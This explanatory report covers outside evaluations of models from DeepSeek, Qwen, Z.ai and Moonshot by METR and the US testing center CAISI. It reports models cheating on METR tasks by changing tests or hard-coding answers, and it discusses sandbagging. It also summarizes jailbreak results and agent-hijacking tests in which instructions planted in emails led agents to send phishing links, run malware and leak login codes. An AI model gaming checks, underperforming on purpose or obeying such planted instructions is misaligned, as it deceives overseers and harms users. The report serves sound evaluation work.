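# Outside testing of AI models from developers with few ties to the AI safety community

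## What outside testing is and which developers it concerns

On June 16, 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released the language model GLM-5.2 and put its weights (the model's trained parameters) online for anyone to download. Z.ai published scores for coding, science and mathematics, but none for the model's skill at attacking computer systems, its resistance to attackers who try to take over an agent running on it, or how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. A US government testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), downloaded the weights, ran the model itself and published results in all three areas. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists no results from the developer in its chapters on cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards.

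Outside testing is when an organization tests a model it did not develop, with or without the developer's help. Internal testing is done by the developer, before or after release. At the largest US companies, outside tests usually supplement a long internal report, but there was no such report for GLM-5.2.

This report refers often to three testing bodies. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and is industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the body's mandate under that newer name, but the July 2026 test reports keep the older one. The UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, is a British government body that tests AI models. METR is a US nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Other organizations also test models. UK AISI and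 Irregular, a private security firm, each ran their own cyber tests on GLM-5.2, and Irregular's appear in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

### Weakly tied developers

A weakly tied developer has few staff, funding, advisory or contractual links to the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, nonprofits, funders and company teams that work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Most of these links are hard to see from outside, so it helps to look at four things anyone can check. The first is whether the developer has published a framework that names the risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The others are whether it employs safety staff, whether it has agreements with outside evaluators, and whether its system cards, which report a new model's test results, cover dangerous capabilities.

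Much of the evidence is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and received survey responses from five of them. The institute is part of the AI safety community, which is a reason to rely more on the evidence it gathered than on its reviewers' grades.

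| Developer | Published risk framework | Safety staff | Outside evaluators | Dangerous-capability results in model documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None | No survey answer | No public mention | None for V4 |
| Alibaba | None | Model-level team and a company security team | No public mention | None for Qwen 3.5 Max |
| Moonshot | Not in the index | Not in the index | UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, July 2026 | Not in the index |
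| Z.ai | None | "Safety Center," 10+ technical staff | None commissioned before release of GLM-5 | One cyber score for GLM-5, given as a capability |
| Mistral | None | No survey answer | No public mention | None for Mistral Large 3 |
| xAI | Yes, August 2025 | Reviewers found no meaningful team | CAISI agreement, May 2026 | Biology, chemistry, cyber and deception for Grok 4.1 |
| Meta | Yes, updated April 2026 | Preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team | Several private firms; no CAISI agreement reported | Biology, chemistry, cyber and loss of control for Muse Spark |

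Moonshot's row is mostly empty because the index does not cover the company, not because anyone looked and found nothing. For the other developers, the label is a matter of degree. Meta shows most of the signs of a well-connected developer, and its evaluators include Irregular and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behavior. Yet Herald Business, relaying a New York Times report based on anonymous sources, described Meta as the only major US developer outside the government's testing arrangement. xAI is nearly the reverse case. It signed up to government testing, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, but its model card for Grok 4.1 names no outside tester and assigns the model no risk level.

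Z.ai's position on this scale has changed within a year. It told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center works on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer what it would normally refuse). It also said it had run its final safety evaluations on the released version of GLM-5, though it published no details of them. In August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. So the company does some internal testing, but outsiders don't have the results.

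Another reason not to read too much into the "None" entries for the Chinese companies is that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all signed safety commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry, which include assessing the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese firms publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with their regulators through other channels. That may be right, but it doesn't help readers learn what DeepSeek V4 can do. Mistral, a French company, has the same gaps, and this explanation doesn't apply to it. It signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit, but still hasn't published a framework.

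### Capability tests, safeguard tests and elicitation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it attempts a task. A safeguard evaluation tests how well the model, or the system around it, refuses or blocks harmful use. The results can differ completely, because a model may be able to write a working attack but refuse to, or may agree immediately but fail to write one that works.

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows the difference between testing capabilities and testing safeguards, because it used one benchmark, ExploitBench, for both. ExploitBench consists of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The capability score is the share of 16 possible markers of success that the model captures, from reproducing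 a crash up to running arbitrary code. For the safeguard test, CAISI used ten of the tasks and counted how many messages, up to a maximum of 300, went by before the model refused to go on or a filter stopped it.

US companies place filters around their models, which CAISI calls system-level safeguards. CAISI had these filters switched off for the capability tests, because a blocked request would have counted as a failed one, and left them on for the safeguard tests. It did not test any model whose developer-trained refusals had been removed, so even its capability scores may be somewhat lower than what a determined user could achieve.

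A second kind of safeguard test uses plain requests. CAISI gave each model 30 openly malicious cyber requests, first unmodified and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. It graded both whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, because a jailbroken model can write pages without saying anything useful. CAISI also graded answers to a parallel set of biology questions for compliance and detail, but not for accuracy, so a high score means that the model answered, not that the answer would work in a laboratory.

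Agent-security tests are similar, but the attacker is a third party rather than the user. In agent hijacking, someone plants instructions in data that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry, to make the agent do the attacker's task instead of the user's. CAISI measures how often this succeeds in a simulated office workspace.

All of these numbers depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, token budget or further training. Small choices can matter a good deal. For the mathematics tests CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that does little more than prescribe a layout for the answer, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. Budgets matter too. CAISI capped its runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, at 500,000 weighted tokens, where

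weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Suppose an agent wrote 200,000 tokens and read 10 million, of which 500,000 were new to it. It would use 200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000 of its budget and run out just before the end. CAISI's scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and CAISI thinks this is likely due to differences in prompt, tooling and budget.

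In safeguard tests, elicitation is the effort put into attacking the model. CAISI tried public jailbreaks and, for hijacking, an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. It did not retrain GLM-5.2 or edit the weights to remove refusals, which anyone who downloads the model can do, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable and its safeguards look stronger. Both errors make the model seem safer than it is, so a low score for capability or attack success from an outside tester deserves more suspicion than a high one.

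Developers have an advantage over outside testers because they know which settings suit their own models. An outside tester can partly make up for this by checking its setup against published scores. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on a graduate-level science test and a mathematics contest before trusting its own configuration, but Z.ai had published no hacking score to reproduce.

### Four kinds of access

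How much a tester can learn depends heavily on how it reaches the model.

When a developer releases a model's weights, a tester can run the model on servers it controls. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on rented cloud hardware, in the compressed format that Z.ai appears to serve to customers. The tester doesn't need permission and is free to retrain the model or inspect its internal workings. The developer does not see the test questions and cannot change the model during testing. But the tester has to pay for the hardware, get the configuration right, and wait until the weights are released. It also learns nothing about filters that the developer runs on its own service. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's interface might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

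Testers can avoid needing their own hardware by using a third-party host, a company that runs open-weight models for paying customers. They then have less control, because the host chooses how the model is compressed and whether to add filters. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service, with its filter active and the model's step-by-step reasoning on, against a third-party host with no filter and the reasoning off. The comparison is a useful warning that "Kimi K3" can refer to more than one setup, but it cannot isolate the filter's effect because the reasoning setting also changed.

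Testers can use the developer's public interface, either a chat page or a paid API, to test what ordinary users get, including any filters. This is often the only way to test a closed model without an agreement with the developer. It suits safeguard tests better than capability tests, because the tester often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. The developer can also see the tester's questions, update the model without notice, or close the account.

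The remaining route is to arrange access with the developer, which is the normal way to test a closed model before release or with its filters off. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for tests both before and after release, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the companies may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This access comes with conditions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that before its latest release no outside evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks, that it capped the number of queries, and that evaluators need its approval to publish results from that period. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of what its evaluators find and decides the final wording. Whether a government could insist on access without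 an agreement depends on the country's laws.

These routes do not correspond to how close a developer is to the safety community. The institute's survey ranks technical access in five levels, from the ordinary interface with its filters active to direct access to a model's weights and internal activity. OpenAI and Meta reported granting outsiders the third level, a version of the model without trained refusals, and Google DeepMind reported granting the second. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 has the fifth. On this one measure, a weakly tied developer that releases its weights is more open to inspection than the companies with the longest safety reports, although the inspection begins after release, when nobody can recall the weights.

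It remains unclear whether outside tests can replace a developer's internal ones, even though they usually come later and the tester knows less about how the model was made, and who deserves credit for the outside tests that take place. Credit depends on counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or group. If government testers had their own reasons to examine DeepSeek and Z.ai, the people who had argued for such testing beforehand may have had less influence than one would infer from the number of published evaluations.

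## METR's 2025 tests of DeepSeek and Qwen

On February 12, 2025, seven weeks after DeepSeek released V3, METR published a test of how well the model could carry out long technical tasks on its own. DeepSeek had no part in the work. The two organizations were not affiliated, according to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, and METR accessed the model through a third-party host. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* followed on March 5 and covered R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. METR's June 27 report covered six models, four from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

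METR looked for signs that a model could carry out cyberattacks, copy itself and keep running without human help, or do AI research. It did not evaluate safeguards.

### From success rates to a time horizon

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

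To measure how long the tasks take humans, METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts to attempt them. For most tasks, it averages the times of those who succeed. These people are skilled but new to the problem, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire, not for someone who already knows the code.

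METR then runs the model several times on each task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

METR estimated that DeepSeek-R1-0528, the version of R1 released on May 28, 2025, had a 50% horizon of 31.2 minutes and an 80% horizon of 3.75 minutes. Those two points give a k of about 0.65, which implies that the model succeeds on about 29% of attempts at two-hour tasks. The same calculation for OpenAI's o3, with horizons of 92 and 20 minutes, gives about 44%. So o3's 50% horizon is about three times as long, but its estimated success rate on two-hour tasks is only 15 percentage points higher.

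### The first two reports

METR ran DeepSeek-V3 on 83 tasks that take people between five minutes and eight hours. It designed all of them to be easier than real autonomous cybercrime, self-replication or automated AI research. A model that fails them is therefore unlikely to manage those activities, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it could. V3's time horizon was 30 minutes, about the same as that of the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR concluded that open-weight models were about six months behind the best models, and that the gap had previously been much wider.

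METR also checked whether the high score DeepSeek had reported for V3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came from memorizing questions in the training data. It tested V3 on versions of the questions paraphrased by another model, and on 18 more that GPQA's creators had never published. V3 did about as well on the paraphrased questions as on the originals, and around 10% better on the unpublished ones. Eighteen questions is a small sample, but a model that had memorized the test should have done worse on both sets.

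The R1 result was more surprising because DeepSeek's own scores had suggested a much better agent. DeepSeek reported that R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points or more on two competitive programming benchmarks. On METR's 76 tasks, R1 had a horizon of 35 minutes, against just under 33 for V3. R1 was good at mathematics and short programs, but it sometimes invented the output of a tool it had not called, and it was bad at recovering from its own mistakes.

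In both reports, METR found no strong evidence that either model could do more on its own than a human expert does in about half an hour. The separate scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, are harder to use because the reports are inconsistent. In the summaries, R1 is level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and V3 is very slightly above it, but in the results sections both models are below it.

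### Six models in June

For the June report, METR used 131 tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST, its larger collection of software, machine-learning and security tasks. It ran each model eight times on every task, for a total of 1,048 runs per model, and added a set of much shorter software tasks to estimate the models' time horizons. It accessed all six models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting the models.

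METR used OpenAI's o4-mini to screen the transcripts for cheating and set the scores of cheating runs to zero. Staff read the transcripts that o4-mini had rated most suspicious and found 38 attempts to cheat in 6,288 runs, 15 of them by R1-0528. Most often, the model had changed the tests or hard-coded the expected answers. None of these attempts earned full marks, and there were too few to affect the ranking.

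The table gives METR's June estimates in minutes, with confidence intervals for the 50% horizon. The bottom six rows show US models that METR used for comparison.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (interval) | 80% horizon | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 (0.7–5) | 0.4 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 (2–11) | 0.9 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 (9–35) | 3.9 | 47% |
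| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 (14–51) | 4.3 | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 (11–42) | 5.3 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 (13–64) | 3.8 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | June 2024 | 18 (9–35) | 3.2 | 48% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 (11–40) | 4.6 | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | October 2024 | 29 (13–58) | 4.6 | 53% |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 39 (18–82) | 6.0 | 56% |
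| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 54 (28–89) | 15.2 | 60% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 92 (46–169) | 20.4 | 65% |

METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were similar to frontier models from late 2024. The conclusion rests mainly on R1-0528's place in the table, between the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which puts it six or seven months behind. The intervals are wide enough to allow other readings, since R1-0528's runs from 13 to 64 minutes and includes the estimates for both the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were released eight months apart. The comparison is probably more reliable than this overlap suggests, because METR gave every model the same tasks, and an unusually hard or easy selection would have lowered or raised all the scores together.

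"Frontier" here means only the best US models. *tdko's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR later gave the June 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a horizon of only 39 minutes. On this measure, R1-0528 was far behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models but fairly close to Google's.

### How far the limits could move the result

METR spent about one working day on elicitation for each model, less than it had spent on some earlier models. V3 performed poorly with METR's usual scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and feeds back the results. Its performance improved significantly when METR switched to a more elaborate scaffold, in which the model proposes six possible commands, rates each one twice and runs the one with the highest average rating.

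Six more points from better elicitation would have been enough to change the June conclusion about R1-0528. Its average score was 54% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60%, so the gain would have put it roughly level with a model three months older than itself, rather than one six or seven months older. To match o3, it would have needed another 11 or 12 points and a time horizon three times as long.

METR was not quite consistent about how much more it could have got out of the models. In its V3 report, it guessed that much more elicitation, including further training for agent work, would not significantly change the results, but later wrote that basic training of this kind could significantly increase the model's abilities as an agent. DeepSeek's updates are some evidence for the first view. V3-0324 and R1-0528 each gained only four or five minutes over the versions they replaced, although DeepSeek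 may not have been aiming at long agent tasks. A lag of three or four months therefore seems possible, but parity with o3 seems unlikely.

The hosting problems METR could detect were a smaller issue. In the R1 test, METR dropped about 3% of runs because the host timed out. Had R1 succeeded or failed in all of those runs, its average score would have moved by less than two points, which in the June data is about the difference between a 27-minute horizon and a 31-minute one. In June, the hosts of Qwen2.5-72B were too unreliable for METR to give the model a larger token budget, though it was the only one of the six models that METR thought might benefit substantially from one. But with a horizon of 5 minutes, Qwen2.5-72B has little bearing on the claim about DeepSeek. It would be harder to notice a host that ran a model slightly wrongly without timing out, and none of the three reports puts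 a limit on that error.

METR also had no defense against sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. No calculation from the scores can put an upper limit on its effect, since a model that hides an ability produces the same failures as one that lacks it. The failures METR described look like ordinary weakness, with V3 repeating the same action and making mistakes in simple arithmetic. This is only weak evidence against sandbagging, though METR also reported no sign of deliberate failure. Sandbagging, faulty hosting and weak elicitation all lower scores, so the horizons are better read as minimums.

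Time horizons from different METR reports are not comparable, because METR changed the tasks. Its estimate for V3 was 30 minutes in February, just under 33 in March and 18 in June, though the model had not changed. The models' relative standing also shifted a little. In March METR called R1 much worse than the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in June their horizons were 27 and 29 minutes.

Part of the explanation may be that the scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with item response theory, which estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of tasks together from the models' successes and failures. It found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Nearly all the DeepSeek and Qwen scores fall in that range, as do those of the US models from mid-2024 to October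 2024. So a small difference in ability could separate V3's 18 minutes from R1-0528's 31, and we can't tell from the data with much confidence whether a model performs at the level of mid-2024 or the end of 2024. Difficulty rises steadily again from 30 minutes upward, and the gap between R1-0528 and o3 lies in that range.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons in minutes much more than the comparison between models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. R1-0528's horizon could then be anywhere from 14 to 72 minutes. But the same error would also shift o3's horizon, so the ratio between the two would stay about the same.

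*How to game the METR plot* raises a more serious objection to the comparison. It criticizes people for drawing large conclusions from METR's estimates, including about US and Chinese models, when the estimates are based on so few tasks. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR originally estimated its horizon at 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. This problem affects the top of the table most, so o3's exact lead is uncertain, but only a much larger error would erase a threefold difference.

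### Chinese models since June 2025

Between the June report and May 8, 2026, METR added one more Chinese model to its public list of time horizons. It added Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, in November 2025. METR ran the model through the host Novita AI and estimated a 50% horizon of 58 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, about the level Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached in February 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR added on the same day, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes on the same version of the test.

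The longest time horizon METR had measured for a Chinese model almost doubled in less than six months, but the leading US model's was still about three times as long, as o3's had been in June. Two comparisons are not enough to establish a trend, particularly as both Chinese models ran on outside hosts.

METR (2026) then replaced its test suite in January. The new suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, and more than twice as many that take people eight hours or longer. METR re-estimated 14 older models on it, but none were Chinese, so the figures for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are still on the old scale.

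METR does not promise to cover every notable model. Its staff time is limited, a single time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and it tends to prioritize evaluations that people use to assess risks from autonomous AI. To test an open-weight model, METR also has to find a host that runs the model correctly and, because most of its tasks are private, keeps no record of the requests. This is easier with US companies. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have also given it access to their models. Anyone may test a downloadable model, but a small nonprofit may find it easiest to test models well when their developers help.

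The 2025 time horizons are now a poor guide to what Chinese models can do. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3, 2026, using benchmark scores rather than time horizons. METR also considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

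## The US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, three months after METR's last report on DeepSeek, CAISI published a much broader evaluation of the company's models. METR had measured the length of tasks the models could complete on their own. CAISI tested their skill at software, hacking, science and mathematics, and examined their cost to use, how easily attackers could misuse them, how often they repeated Chinese government narratives and how widely people had adopted them. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes it as the first comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek by a government agency. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China.

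CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the evaluation used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, leaving six for security and political content.

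CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, as it later did with GLM-5.2's. It may have done the same with gpt-oss, but it had to use GPT-5 and Opus 4 through a hosted service because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release those models' weights. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) incorrectly states that CAISI ran all the models' weights itself.

### Performance

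NIST reported that the best US model beat V3.1, the strongest of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. It said the gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best US model solved over 20% more. CAISI published scores for eight of the benchmarks in December 2025, when it compared the same models with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

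| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
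| GPQA (graduate science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

The 20% appears to be a relative figure, not a difference in percentage points. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 led V3.1 by 12 points, solving about 22% more tasks. On the two cyber benchmarks, the best US model solved over 80% more tasks, so "over 20%" is true but greatly understates the gap in hacking. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives the range as 20% to 80%.

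DeepSeek did much better in the other subjects. GPT-5 was ahead of V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, but V3.1 beat Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics tests. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, the only US model in the group that anyone could download, on everything except cyber. Some of the gaps are also small in absolute terms. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so GPT-5's 14-point lead there is about four problems.

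CAISI found a much larger improvement between R1 and R1-0528 than METR had. R1-0528's score on Cybench was more than double R1's, and its score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 25% to 45%, while METR's estimate of the model's time horizon rose only from 27 to 31 minutes. This may be because METR's more elaborate scaffold made up for some of R1's weakness at using tools, which METR had noticed. DeepSeek may also have trained the update on tasks closer to CAISI's than to METR's.

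The software scores are the most disputed. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, compared CAISI's results with DeepSeek's own and found them close on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI's score was far lower than DeepSeek's, which Lambert and Brand blame on a weak harness (or scaffold). CAISI had also noticed the discrepancy. According to Daily Security Review, it attributed such differences to agent setups, token budgets, tools, randomness and variations in the dataset, and warned readers to be careful with developers' own figures.

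A weak harness would lower the US models' scores as well, so it could explain the gap only if it lowered DeepSeek's score more. CAISI's results on this benchmark do tend to be low for all models. V3.1 would have had to lose 12 points more than Opus 4 to account for the whole gap, which is possible. To explain the cyber results, it would have had to lose at least 30 points more than the best US model, which is much harder to believe. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) proposes running each model in the harness it works best with, using prompts written for it. This would come closer to measuring each model's full ability, but the tester would be comparing combinations of models and software.

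Of the capabilities commonly associated with catastrophic risk, CAISI measured only hacking. The published findings include no test of whether the models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, copy themselves and keep running without human help, automate AI research, or deceive the people overseeing them. GPQA includes biology and chemistry questions, but they test academic knowledge. METR's June report had partly covered autonomy for R1 and R1-0528. V3.1 came out later, and METR never added it to its public list of time horizons.

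### The cost comparison

The finding that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable US one was a surprise because DeepSeek was known for low prices. CAISI compared the cost of completing the benchmark tasks rather than the price per token. That cost depends on both the price of each token and the number of tokens the model needs. For example, a hypothetical model priced at half as much per token that needs three times as many tokens would cost 50% more for the same job. Ticong reports that the totals included retries and tool calls.

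CAISI compared V3.1's cost with that of GPT-5-mini, a smaller US model, because it wanted a model that performed about as well as V3.1. Using GPT-5 would have mixed a difference in price with a difference in ability. Across the 13 performance benchmarks, GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1.

Hartford, who makes "uncensored" open models, wrote the harshest critique of the evaluation, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. It complains that CAISI alleged a higher cost per token for DeepSeek and gave no methodology. The complaint is mistaken, because CAISI compared cost per task and explained how it had picked the reference model. But CAISI compared only one pair of models, and NIST's heading for the result refers to DeepSeek models and comparable US models in general.

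The result also went out of date quickly. CAISI used the prices companies charge for API access, and CryptoRank reports that DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than 50% in the weeks around the evaluation, when it released newer models that performed about as well. If those models used as many tokens as V3.1, the dollar's worth of work would have cost less than 50 cents, and DeepSeek would have been cheaper than GPT-5-mini. In 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its US reference model on five of seven benchmarks. API prices also matter little to a company that runs the weights on its own hardware, since its costs depend on the hardware and how fully that hardware is used.

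### Agent hijacking

CAISI began developing its hijacking tests before R1 came out. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes how CAISI staff adapted AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich with simulated offices, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack channels. An agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task, and the attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which this happens.

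CAISI added more harmful attacks to the framework, such as getting the agent to download and run an unknown program, send a user's files to an attacker, or email a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The DeepSeek evaluation covered similar harms. In simulation, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but agents running on it were still, on average, 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents running on US frontier models. R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models, according to Ticong. Daily Security Review reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading US model sent none.

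The absolute rates are more informative than the ratio, which small changes in the US rate can alter greatly when that rate is close to zero. DeepSeek's 37% is about nine times the US rate of 4%, but it would be more than eighteen times a US rate of 2%. The ratio also depends on how good the attacks are. In the January experiments, the strongest existing attack hijacked Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks specifically for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. If attacks hijacked a US model 40% of the time, DeepSeek's rate could be at most two and a half times as high.

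Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. On a set of five tasks, CAISI's average success rate against Claude rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. So a low success rate in a test that allows one attempt per scenario doesn't mean that an agent is safe from someone who can keep sending emails.

The evidence that DeepSeek's models were weaker is better than the evidence for how much weaker they were. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once, but some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, while the reverse was much less common. If DeepSeek's models fit this pattern, stronger attacks would raise the hijacking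 rates for US models without lowering DeepSeek's.

### Jailbreaks

In the jailbreak tests, CAISI combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique and measured how many the models answered. R1-0528, again the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94%, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Ticong gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for US models in tests that included requests about phishing and malware. The 94% falls just below Ticong's range for DeepSeek, which suggests that the two sets of figures come from different requests or scoring methods.

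Cisco had already tested R1 alongside a wider range of models and found it extremely easy to jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek, Cisco ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 100% of the time against R1, 26% against OpenAI's o1, and between 36% and 96% against the remaining models. This supports CAISI's result for DeepSeek, but it also shows that at least one other model was almost as easy to jailbreak. The contrast between DeepSeek and "US models" would have been less stark if CAISI had compared DeepSeek with a worse-defended model.

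### Political narratives and adoption

For the political tests, CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. It listed Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading and checked how many appeared in the answers. CAISI later ran a similar test on Kimi K2 Thinking, in which a model's score was the average percentage of the party's talking points that it agreed with per question.

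V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for US models. NIST wrote in its summary that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the US models did. That ratio fits V3.1's Chinese answers, but in English the model repeated only about twice as many. CAISI ran the weights itself, so the bias must come from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. A test of the public chat page could not have distinguished between the two.

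Hartford objects that CAISI did not test US models for American bias, and that a model trained on Chinese data under Chinese censorship laws will naturally reflect Chinese views. The test doesn't show whether DeepSeek's models are more partisan overall than US models, because a model could score zero on it and still repeat every misleading claim made by the US government. But the explanation about training data doesn't contradict the finding. The finding is mainly useful to people building products that answer political questions, and has little to do with dangerous capabilities.

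CAISI measured adoption by counting downloads and use through other companies' services. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but DeepSeek released R1 that month, so the rise starts from a low base. On OpenRouter, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the US open-weight model CAISI used for comparison.

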